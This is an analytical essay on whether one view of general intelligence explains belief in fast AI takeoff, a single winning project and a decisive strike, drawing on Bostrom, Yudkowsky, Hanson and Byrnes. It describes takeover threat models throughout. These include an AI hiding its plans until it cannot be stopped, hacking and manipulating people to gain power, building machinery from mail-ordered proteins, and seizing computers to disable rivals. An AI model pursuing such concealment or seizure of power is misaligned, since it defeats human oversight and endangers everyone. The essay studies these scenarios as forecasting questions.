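# Whether one view of general intelligence lies behind belief in a fast AI takeover

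## What a fast takeover means and what it takes to believe in one

A fast AI takeover is a scenario in which an artificial intelligence goes from modest ability to far beyond human ability within days or months, outpaces every rival, and takes control of the world before anyone can respond effectively. The best-known account is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's account, researchers build a system that can work on its own design. It becomes better at that work than they are, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner, until it is a superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds people in virtually every field. It hides its plans until people can no longer stop it, then acts openly. The most sudden version, in which the ability of a single machine in one place rises abruptly, has an older name, "foom".

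In 2014 this was a thought experiment about machines that did not exist. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) now reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and urges governments to prepare for years of progress arriving within months. The speed of AI progress has also become a policy question. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, to slow development so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

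### Three claims that come apart

The scenario combines three claims, about speed, rivals and power. A person can consistently accept some of them and reject the rest.

Fast takeoff is the claim that AI will go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in days to months. Such a takeoff could involve one system or many. Suppose a new training method leaks in its first week and six companies make the same leap at the same time. The takeoff would be fast, but no company would be far ahead, and each could hold the others in check. Chan and colleagues allow for something like this when they note that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

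A single winner is an outcome in which one project or AI system pulls far ahead of all others. A company could take twenty years to get there, building on a small yearly advantage and obeying the law throughout. A single winner is also a narrower idea than a "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. Neither requires AI or a single winner.

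A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition if it chooses to. A decisive strike is the use of that advantage to take control before anyone can respond effectively. A project can be far ahead and still lack the advantage, or have it and never strike. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it made no decisive strike. Whether it had the advantage was disputed in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book that the researcher Katja Grace ran. One reader suggested that a few bombs, quickly replenished, could have won the United States the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects more generally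 that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power, an objection the reading group took up in *Superintelligence 8*.

A strike could come without a fast takeoff or a project far ahead in general ability. One reader of Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) imagined an AI that excels only in one field on which civilization depends, such as warfare or financial trading, and can outwit the people who try to stop it. Such a system could win even if it developed slowly and its rivals had about the same general ability.

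Some writers ask separately how fast a takeoff will be and whether one power will come to dominate. In *Plan B for strong AI* (2020), the historian Michael Bess asks whether the takeoff will be hard (fast) or soft (slow) and, if it is soft, whether a global hegemon will emerge.

### Speed, and where it could come from

Bostrom measures the speed of a takeoff by how long a machine takes to go from matching an ordinary adult in general ability to far exceeding the combined ability of humanity. This is separate from when the takeoff happens, so a person can expect it in a hundred years and still expect it to take only an afternoon.

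In Grace's summary of Bostrom's categories, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom chose the boundaries based on what people could still do in each case. During a slow takeoff, they could negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another. In a moderate one, they would have to rely on the institutions and security systems already in place, and in a fast one, the outcome would depend almost entirely on earlier preparations. A two-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, though most people who argue about fast takeoff would call it fast.

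To think about which kind is likely, Bostrom uses a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves in response to a given amount of effort. These quantities have no agreed units, so the formula can help sort arguments but cannot predict a date by itself.

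Suppose a system's monthly progress equals the effort spent improving it divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve, and that superintelligence is 100 points above human level. With 100 units of effort and a recalcitrance of 50, the system gains 2 points a month and needs 50 months. The time needed could fall to two months in either of two ways. Recalcitrance could drop to 2, perhaps because the system can suddenly learn from everything people have written. Or effort could rise to 2,500 units, as money and researchers pour in or the system joins the work. Even if recalcitrance doubled to 100, 5,000 units of effort would still produce superintelligence in two months. So a person can believe that intelligence gets harder and harder to improve and still expect a fast takeoff.

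Effort has an obvious way of growing, since the thing that improves may be the thing that does the improving. Bostrom calls the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further progress the "crossover". If all the effort comes from the system, so that optimization power equals its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance is a constant *k*, the formula becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which gives *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*)

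where *A* is the intelligence at the start. That is exponential growth. With *k* at one month, the system doubles about every three weeks and grows a thousandfold in about seven months. Bostrom also works through a case in which difficulty falls as ability rises. Outside effort alone had been doubling the system's ability every 18 months, and at the crossover the system's own effort matches it. The next doubling then takes seven and a half months, and the thousandfold mark arrives in just under 18. On paper the curve reaches infinity at 18 months. Physical limits would bend it before then.

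Much here depends on the crossover, and Grace gives an example of how far from it an ordinary organization is. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5% of their working hours, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is too small to notice. If Google's products also organized its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and planned their meals, a 10% improvement to all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to matter.

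Grace also broke Bostrom's argument into ten steps to see what a person has to accept. Effort has to rise once AI reaches human level. Difficulty has to hold steady or fall around the same time, and must not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. The step she thought most open to dispute is that a high ratio of effort to difficulty before the crossover will either produce explosive growth by itself or mean that the crossover is close. Grace did not find the argument convincing as it stood. One of her worries was about effort. She compared funding for renewable energy since the 1970s with measures of the technology's progress and saw surprisingly little connection. This is only one technology, and money is a rough measure of skilled work, but the formula is not much use until somebody can explain how effort turns into progress. Bostrom himself concluded that a fast or moderate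 takeoff looks more likely, and that a slow one cannot be ruled out.

### From speed to a single winner

To judge whether a takeoff would have a single winner, Bostrom compares its length with the usual time gap between competing projects. For six twentieth-century military and space technologies, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, he put the gap between the leading country and its nearest follower at between one month and five years. If a takeoff lasted only days, which is shorter than any of those gaps, the leading project would finish before the next one began, and a single winner would be very likely. Several projects would probably go through a takeoff together if it lasted decades, since that is longer than all of the gaps.

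A moderate takeoff could go either way. Even if two projects' takeoffs overlap, one can finish with far greater capabilities than the other. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leading project has a six-month head start. Each project takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes in month twelve, the follower is in its sixth month, three months short of the crossover. The lead remains six months, but it now separates a superintelligence from a system that people are still improving mostly by hand. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) describes the implication, which is that a single project might become advanced enough relative to the others to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals are. Brundage adds that the book hardly settles whether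 this would happen.

Some people who otherwise disagree with Bostrom accept that a fast takeoff would give one project a decisive lead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting in Grace's reading group, agreed that this would happen if a project's abilities jumped quickly enough, especially if few people saw the jump coming. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that speed is not necessary, because a long enough lead would give a project a decisive advantage even in a gradual transition.

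### A common cause, a chain or copying

People tend to accept or reject these claims together, although the claims are logically separate. Those who expect a fast takeoff also tend to expect a single winner and a strike that nobody can counter. Surveys and forecasting tournaments can measure how strong this tendency is. The pattern appears in the best-known debate on the subject, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, argued at length over foom. They disagreed about both the speed of the takeoff and the chance that one AI takes over the world.

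One proposed explanation is that all three beliefs come from a single view of general intelligence. On this "compact" view, intelligence rests on a few simple principles, and finding them would give great and quickly improvable ability in every field. Such a discovery could make progress sudden, put its finder far ahead, and supply the skills for a takeover. Hanson holds a version of the rival "many-parts" view, on which intelligence is a large collection of separate skills and tools, with no single place to improve it. If this explanation is right, a person's view of intelligence is a common cause of the three beliefs, so people who hold one tend to hold the others.

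For example, in an office of 100 people, half heard a radio forecast of heavy rain. Of those 50, 40 expect the evening train to run late and 40 expect that evening's football match to be cancelled. Of the 50 who missed the forecast, 10 expect a late train and 10 expect a cancelled match. Nobody has discussed any of this, and within each group, people who expect one are no more likely than the rest to expect the other. So 32 of the people who heard the forecast expect both, compared with 2 of those who missed it.

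Across the whole office, people who expect a late train are also more likely to expect no match. Of the 50 who expect a late train, 34 (68%) expect no match, compared with 16 (32%) of the 50 who expect the train on time. Among those who heard the radio forecast, however, 80% expect no match whether or not they expect a late train. This pattern is a sign of a common cause, rather than of worry about trains making people worry about football. Once we know who heard the forecast, knowing one of a person's beliefs doesn't help us predict the other. If the radio station withdrew the forecast, both beliefs would weaken.

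The pattern would be different if one belief caused the other. Suppose the visiting team is traveling on that same train. An employee who expects the train to be late then has a reason to expect no match, and the two beliefs would stay connected even among people who had all heard the same forecast. Persuading someone that the train will run on time would also change their mind about the match. Bostrom's argument from the gaps between rival projects connects two beliefs in this way. It goes from a fast takeoff to a single winner, and someone with no opinion about the nature of intelligence could follow it.

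Copying produces a third pattern. If a colleague announces over lunch that the train will be late and the match is off, others at the table may repeat both claims without having heard a forecast or thought about how the team travels. Where employees had lunch then predicts what they believe. For opinions about AI, the equivalent of the lunch table is a shared employer, a circle of friends or a website the whole group reads. The explanations can also hold at the same time. A person might adopt the compact view from friends, infer from it that takeoff will be fast, and then conclude by Bostrom's argument that there will be a single winner.

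## The view that intelligence is compact, and how the three beliefs follow from it

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the compact view. In a live debate with Robin Hanson in 2011, he guessed that researchers still needed about ten major insights to build a mind. He thought one was too few, a hundred seemed unlikely, and a thousand was far too many. The transcript appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which also collects the 2008 blog posts in which the two first argued about foom.

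Yudkowsky based his guess partly on the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information. He considered at least 90% of it junk, and the remaining 30,000 or so genes have to build the rest of the body as well as the brain. Instructions that short cannot list what an adult knows, such as the words of a language or the rules of chess, so they can only describe something that learns. Hanson thought most of a mind's power lies in what it has learned.

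### What human evolution suggests

A design can be short and still be very hard to improve. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used human evolution to judge how hard it is to improve intelligence. If each gain had been much harder to get than the one before, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. He accepts that these are arbitrary points in the fossil record, but brain size and the sophistication of tools also seem to have grown at a steady or rising pace.

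Yudkowsky's second argument starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy for something else, such as fighting disease. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better brain designs made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain is also only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which counts against the idea that every step up in intelligence takes an exponentially larger computer.

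The mathematics of natural selection also limits how small the gains can have been. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of *N* individuals, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. One that raises it by only 0.03% has a 0.06% chance and needs about 87,500 generations, or more than two million years. If the benefits of better brains had become that small, human brains would hardly have evolved.

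These arguments make it hard to believe that intelligence became drastically harder to improve on the way to modern humans, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Evolution rewards offspring, and Yudkowsky concedes that a slightly cleverer person might have won far more mates without being much better at solving problems. The evolutionary record also includes no species more intelligent than humans, so it can't confirm Yudkowsky's reasonable view that there is no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level.

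To apply the evidence from evolution to engineering, Yudkowsky must also assume that the steps that were easy for evolution will be easy for engineers. Evolution went from *Homo erectus* to modern humans so quickly that he would be astonished if researchers needed eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match modern humans. The assumption makes sense if researchers build something like a brain. But chess programs beat people without resembling one, and Yudkowsky admits that if AI reached the *Homo erectus* level by a route like that, the step to modern human ability could take a long time.

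It is also unclear how much individual brains contribute to human success. People can talk and write, so knowledge builds up over generations in a way it cannot among chimpanzees. If that ability was a threshold that our species crossed once, further improvements to brains might bring much smaller gains. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, since AI systems could copy complete skills from one to another, but he leaves the question open.

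### Reinvested thinking and slow institutions

Evolution improved brains at a pace that did not depend on how clever they already were. An AI that works on its own design would use each gain to find the next one. Yudkowsky compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of further splits that one split causes, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

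The output grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of an explosion depends on how much each round yields and how long a round takes. Yudkowsky expects each improvement to an AI to lead to more than one further improvement. He also expects the AI to make many of these by rewriting its software or renting computers, without waiting years for new chip factories.

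Yudkowsky describes two other possibilities. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1, because each round of thinking yields much less than the last, and AI levels off. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up economic growth without any one system racing ahead. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this second view to Hanson, but thinks such a smooth middle course is unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to keep a self-improving machine on a human timescale. However, the world economy has also reinvested its discoveries for a very long time, and its growth has stayed roughly exponential. Yudkowsky answers that the economy has never been able to reinvest in better brains. This difference is real, but it isn't enough by itself to determine the value of *k*.

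To outpace the world, one AI also has to think more productively than all the people working on the same problems. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete with them. A naive calculation puts humanity's total far out of reach, at about 10²⁶ operations a second, by assuming seven billion people who each have 100 trillion connections between brain cells, firing about 100 times a second. Yudkowsky thinks the useful figure is far lower because most people are not scientists, each scientist spends years learning what others already know, and scientists can share ideas only through slow channels such as speech.

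Yudkowsky's example of how badly people combine their efforts is a 1999 chess game played over the internet between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by majority vote. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and said that this weakened the example substantially. Voting on chess moves is also a poor model of research, since scientists can work on different problems and use one another's results. Yudkowsky's broader claim is that adding scientists has done little to speed up science, though he notes that this kind of sociology is not really his field. The claim matters to his argument because if human institutions are much more productive than he thinks, an AI could improve itself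 quickly and still trail the rest of the world.

### Byrnes's shorter route to a fast takeoff

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, gave the clearest recent version of the compact view in 2025. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the large language models behind today's chatbots lack. Those models learn mainly by imitating enormous amounts of human writing. He expects somebody to find a different, more brain-like method, probably in 5 to 25 years, and thinks superintelligence would follow with very little further work. His argument for a sudden takeoff doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

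Byrnes cites the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, as evidence that such a method exists. The cortex consists of around 100 million similar units, each with about six layers. He regards it as one learning method repeated many times, and as the main source of human intelligence. He adds that even if readers doubt this, the design of the whole brain has to fit in about 25,000 genes, which also have to describe the rest of the body. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

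This shows that a general learner can have a short description, but that description may still be hard to find. A password of twelve random characters, for example, could take centuries to guess. Byrnes accepts the point, and says valuable technologies rarely appear suddenly when someone could have invented them many years earlier, with wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as exceptions. A long search would delay the takeoff without making it slower once it began.

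The more serious extra premise is that language models will not reach superintelligence first. Byrnes states this belief without arguing for it. He says learning by imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. That claim has become harder to defend, because developers also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model trained this way can find solutions that no person has written down. Byrnes doubts that this training will take language models to superintelligence either. His test of general intelligence is whether AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

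Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. By his estimate, training would take a thousandth of the computation that companies were spending on language models in 2022. This guess relies on his views about which calculations the brain performs, and on much of the brain's detail being unnecessary. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about three thousand times the memory of a high-end gaming card. If his guess were too low by a factor of a thousand, a large company could still afford the computers, but the small group in his scenario would struggle to.

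Byrnes expects that once the new method is clearly relevant to general intelligence, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. The upper figure is two years of work for fifteen people. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a detailed scenario based on language models, which puts the same gap at millions of person-years. His number is low because he thinks a brain-like system cannot get a head start by imitating people. It has to work its way up to human understanding from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to match a skilled human player and very little more to far surpass people. Any obstacle to superintelligence that Byrnes can think of would also have stopped the system from becoming useful. Once it is useful, its makers can give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and copy it.

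AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of its game and received a clear result at the end of every match. Running a company or doing medical research provides neither, so the analogy supports Byrnes only if the new method can learn from slow and messy feedback, as people do.

Byrnes also has to assume that the first working version will be close to as efficient as the method can get. Otherwise researchers could spend years finding improvements, and progress would be gradual. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he checks this assumption against the history of language models. He relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time to measure their effect,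 and could account for less than a tenfold gain at small scales. Byrnes concludes that much of the apparent progress came from one change, the switch to the transformer. This is the design behind today's language models, and its advantage grows with the size of the model.

A second comparison fits this. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, cost about $43,000 then and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests one way the total might break down:

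6 (cheaper hardware) × 8 (better data) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) = 600

Byrnes does not expect a brain-like system to depend on collected training data, so apart from the hardware, only the last two factors would carry over, and together they come to 12.5. If early versions of the new method are about 12.5 times less efficient than they could be, and an efficient version can run on one graphics card, then a dozen cards would make up the difference, and no one would have to wait through a long period of refinement. Byrnes calls his comparison with language models fairly weak evidence. He made the breakdown quickly and says he has never trained a language model.

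This reasoning leads Byrnes to expect a takeoff of between zero and two years. In his view, training a system up to the level of a human adult might take a couple of weeks, and a single training run could conceivably pass both the point of obvious relevance and superintelligence. A takeoff of a few weeks would fit the definition of fast as "days to months", but one of two years would not, so his range only partly supports the belief in a fast takeoff.

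He also expects a sudden jump to leave few useful intermediate versions. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2021 discussion of takeoff speeds with Christiano. He said that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful airplane, but these were not machines that flew 80% slower. The comparison fits a method that does almost nothing until its last part is in place. It would fit intelligence less well if each of Yudkowsky's ten missing insights made AI somewhat better. Researchers might then find one every five years, improving AI gradually over half a century.

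Byrnes and Yudkowsky disagree about how much self-improvement matters. Yudkowsky considers it the main reason to expect an intelligence explosion. Byrnes thinks it would only shorten a takeoff that was already short, since an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would be just as capable in every other field. In terms of Bostrom's formula, Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, so his argument doesn't require a large increase in effort. Proof that AI research has to wait for new chips would therefore weaken Yudkowsky's argument but leave most of Byrnes's unaffected. If ordinary language models reached superintelligence, Byrnes's starting assumption would be wrong, but Yudkowsky's argument about reinvestment could still apply.

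### Unexploited opportunities and decisive power

Byrnes gets from superintelligence to a decisive strategic advantage using the idea of "free energy", which he traces to Yudkowsky and Christiano. The term refers to opportunities to gain power or influence that nobody has yet taken, such as profitable businesses no one has started, computers no one has hacked or properly secured, and people no one has manipulated or warned against manipulation.

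More capable agents can find more opportunities to exploit. An amateur hacker may find no way into a bank's network, a skilled one may find a single way in, and a superintelligence may find hundreds. If a system far better than any expert appears within two years, many opportunities open up to it at once, and nobody else can take them. Byrnes compares this to a mountain of gunpowder. By his account, even a system that started with a few chips could use them to get more, and then use those to get still more.

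As a defense, Christiano has proposed that well-behaved AI systems use up the free energy first. They could repair software flaws, and companies could use them to take the profitable opportunities. Byrnes replies that this would only work against a system slightly better than they are. If superintelligence arrived after moderately capable AI had been spreading around the world for five years, it could still outbid or crush everything already there. He thinks the same would be true if progress came in three steps or five, since at least one would be large enough to make this possible.

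That depends on the number of steps and the time between them. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is a thousand times better than today's AI at finding and using such opportunities. Two equal steps would each multiply ability by about 32, three would each multiply it by 10, and ten would each only double it. Probably no one could stop a system with a 32-fold advantage, but thousands of rivals and defenders might stop one with a twofold advantage. But if all ten steps happened within two years, the rest of the world would have only about ten weeks to catch up after each one. So Byrnes's argument is strong if a new method brings a sudden jump in ability, and much weaker if superintelligence comes from a long series of small gains.

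The argument also assumes that greater thinking ability becomes power in the physical world quickly enough. In Yudkowsky's usual example, an AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build tiny machines that can make almost anything. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the first part in 2020, by predicting the shapes of most natural proteins, and this did not lead to a takeover. Yudkowsky's scenario also needs an AI that can design new molecular machinery and get it to work after very few experiments, which he considers easy for a superintelligence. Hanson said in 2008 that taking over the world might require more than a few proteins ordered by mail.

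### A compact method is also easy to copy

The compact view seems to support all three beliefs, but it also gives a reason to doubt that there would be a single winner. A method simple enough for a small group to discover is probably simple enough for other groups to copy. Byrnes expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands of individuals and organizations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He presents this as a reason governments could not control the technology, but it is equally a reason one project might not be able to keep it to itself.

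In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky separated two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a small program exists that could learn everything people know at enormous speed. The second is whether one basement project would develop such a program long before the others. The compact view answers only the first question.

Yudkowsky argued for the second belief in 2008 by pointing to the differences between AI systems. AI researchers at the time wrote their own programs and could rarely use parts of anyone else's. He thought one system's improvements would stay inside it, much as useful mutations in our ancestors never reached chimpanzees. The field has since become more uniform. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that all of today's models use the same basic transformer design (quoted by Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). Developers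 also pass on abilities through "distillation", which means training one model on the output of another. Yudkowsky's premise could become true again if a secretive group built something very different. In 2013, he acknowledged that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared ideas, and said this had made him take Hanson's picture of many cooperating systems more seriously.

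He still expected a single winner, because he expected the returns to thinking to be very large. If a trick produced superintelligence five seconds after someone found it, it would hardly matter how easily others could copy it, since nobody else would be likely to find it within those five seconds. With a slower explosion, a project that started seven days ahead might still be able to shut down its rivals if most of the growth came at the end. So Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, thought a single winner was likely because the takeoff would be fast, and the compactness of intelligence supports that conclusion only by making the takeoff fast.

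The leader's head start depends heavily on how much of the method is public. Suppose 100 groups are looking for the missing core, and each would take 100 years on average to find it alone. On average, the first will succeed after about a year and the second about a year later. Now suppose the groups share their results as they go. When the first one finishes, the others need only the last piece. If that makes them ten times as likely to find it in any given month, the gap falls to about five weeks. If someone leaks the finished method, the gap falls to roughly the length of a training run, which Byrnes estimates at a couple of weeks.

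Byrnes thinks the research leading up to the discovery will mostly be public, with people testing small models and posting papers and code. This makes it plausible that a small, unknown team will succeed and start a takeoff. But other groups will have nearly everything that team had, which is likely to shorten its lead.

A two-week lead could still be enough. Byrnes assumes that the new systems would learn at least 100 times as fast as people. If they also worked at that speed, each copy would do almost four years of thinking in two weeks, and the leader could run many copies. But two weeks allows only four rounds of experiments with a laboratory that takes 72 hours to fill an order. The leader would have plenty of time if it could win through hacking, trading and persuasion, but if it had to invent and build new machinery, a rival might be running the same method before the leader was ready.

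The rate at which followers catch up in today's AI suggests how much the length of the takeoff matters. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, gives a best guess that the computation needed to match a given level of ability will fall about 20-fold over the next year, with a range of 2 to 200. At a 20-fold rate, a follower who waits two years needs 400 times less computation than the leader did, while one who waits two weeks needs only about 11% less. Byrnes's range for the takeoff includes both lengths of time, which suggest very different outcomes.

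The leader could also try to stop others from following. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky noted that any number of people can use the same good design, whereas an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs. This is the best version of the first-mover argument, because it accepts that the method will spread. The argument is strong if superintelligence needs large data centers, which a leader could seize or disable. If one gaming card is enough, as Byrnes's low estimate implies, getting rid of rivals altogether would be harder, because the leader would have to find and control an enormous number of privately owned machines. The leader could still have a million copies of itself for every one that a rival had.

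Byrnes also mentions the possibility that one group is far ahead, keeps its method secret and uses its lead to slow down and test its system. He doubts that this would gain more than months. The delay would also give a spy or a departing employee more time to pass the method on.

### How far each belief follows

Fast takeoff is the belief that follows most directly from the compact view. If a few principles give AI great ability that can be improved quickly, AI should pass human level soon after researchers find the last of them. Takeoff could still be slow if researchers find the principles one at a time, with useful but limited AI at each stage, or if a simple learner needs years of experience, as children do. Someone who holds the compact view can therefore expect a slow takeoff, but they need a particular reason to.

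The view also makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely, partly for reasons unrelated to speed. If one underlying ability is behind success in every field, a system that is very good at science should also be very good at hacking, strategy and persuasion, without a separate research project for each. Whether that is enough depends on how many opportunities the rest of the world has left open, which cannot be determined from a theory of intelligence. Whether the AI would use its advantage is a separate question. Yudkowsky writes that what a sufficiently powerful AI does will depend mainly on its preferences, and Byrnes argues separately that a brain-like AI would be indifferent to human welfare. A reader could accept this section's claims about intelligence, reject Byrnes's argument, and expect an AI that could take over the world but would not do so.

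Of the three beliefs, the belief in a single winner follows least clearly from the compact view. A simple method makes the takeoff faster, which favors the leader, but it is also easier for others to copy. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how well the method is kept secret and how quickly the first system can act outside a computer. So if the compact view ties the three beliefs together, two people who share it should usually agree about the speed of takeoff, but they could easily disagree about a single winner if only one of them expects the method to leak.

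## The view that intelligence is many accumulated parts, and why it rejects all three

Robin Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. On this definition, a mind's intelligence is like a country's wealth. It sums up thousands of separate things, so an engineer who wants to raise it has no single part to work on. Hanson made this argument in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

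In Hanson's account, evolution filled the human brain with modules, specialized parts that each do one sort of job well, and most tasks need many of them at once. Programmers have built up libraries of software modules in a similar way. This work is slow because software tends to fail when conditions change, and programmers then write many new modules that closely resemble old ones. Hanson thinks a system probably needs thousands of good modules to perform well across a wide range of tasks, and also needs thousands to innovate across that range.

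Suppose a system has 1,000 equally important modules. An idea that makes one of them ten times better raises the average by only 0.9%, and doubling the average would take 112 such ideas, each for a different module.

People who hold the compact view reply that nobody has to design the modules one at a time, since one kind of brain serves surgeons, pilots and accountants. If learning builds the modules, a better way of learning improves all 1,000 at once. Hanson answers that learning also has many parts, so a project would have to get much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He adds in his book *The Age of Em* that people are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter to their ancestors (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). This claim is hard to weigh against the example of the three professions, since people seldom make a profession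 of things they cannot learn to do.

### How one project could out-innovate the world

Hanson expects machines to eventually become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and he accepts that they may greatly speed up economic growth. But he doubts foom, or a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources takes over within weeks. The project would have to improve its software faster than everyone else put together, even though they are already trying hard to innovate, and Hanson asks what could give it such an advantage.

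The project would need an enormous advantage. If it starts with one hundred-thousandth of the world's ability to innovate and has four weeks to catch up, its ability must double relative to everyone else's about every 1.7 days. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubles every fifteen years. Feedback does not close the gap by itself, because better software also helps the project's competitors write software. If everyone's ability doubles every month, the project still has one hundred-thousandth of the total.

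A project also has to pay for its growth. Innovators usually sell access to their inventions, which funds the next invention but lets customers build on the last one. A project that hides its inventions keeps them from rivals but gives up that revenue. AI companies partly avoid this tradeoff because they can rent out a model while keeping their training methods secret. Rivals can still learn from the model's output, but this arrangement favors a leader more than the one Hanson described.

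Hanson compares the foom scenario to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Told that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal, they might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry, carrying it into the town square and ordering everyone to bow. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places.

A commenter in a later Overcoming Bias thread pointed out that the analogy depends on whether the blacksmith stands for a person, a country or a continent. No individual took over the world with industry, but some countries gained a large advantage, and Europe as a whole more or less did take over. This is a good objection to the idea that spread-out inventions always leave power spread out. It is weaker as support for foom, because Europe's rise took centuries and its countries kept fighting one another.

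### One reason to reject all three beliefs

If ability comes from thousands of parts, a fast takeoff by one system requires thousands of improvements within weeks or months. For a single winner to emerge, most of those improvements have to happen in one place, even though firms everywhere make and sell parts. A decisive strike has to succeed against defenders who own nearly the same parts. Hanson explains this last step in *The Age of Em*, where he says the project has to become better than the rest of the world at innovation or theft, even though the rest of the world has its own AIs and guards its property. A person who starts from Hanson's definition can therefore reject all three beliefs without a separate theory of treaties, weapons or computer chips.

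Supporters of the compact view can answer the objection about the strike with Byrnes's argument that a sudden jump in ability opens up opportunities nobody has guarded. That argument assumes the jump, so it depends on whether one discovery can improve everything at once.

Hanson's argument is strongest against the claim that a single project will win. It concerns one project's share of the world's ability, so it allows for AI improving very quickly everywhere at once. Rapid progress across the whole industry is therefore only weak evidence against it. Hanson would have much more trouble explaining one company that kept pulling further ahead of the others.

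### Hanson's explanation of the disagreement

In the same comment thread, a reader asked Hanson whether he had read Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He had not, but after looking at it he wrote that it confirmed what he took to be Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking one project could grow much faster than the rest. That reason was the importance of architecture, meaning the overall design of a system as opposed to its details. Hanson said he had not seen architecture matter that much.

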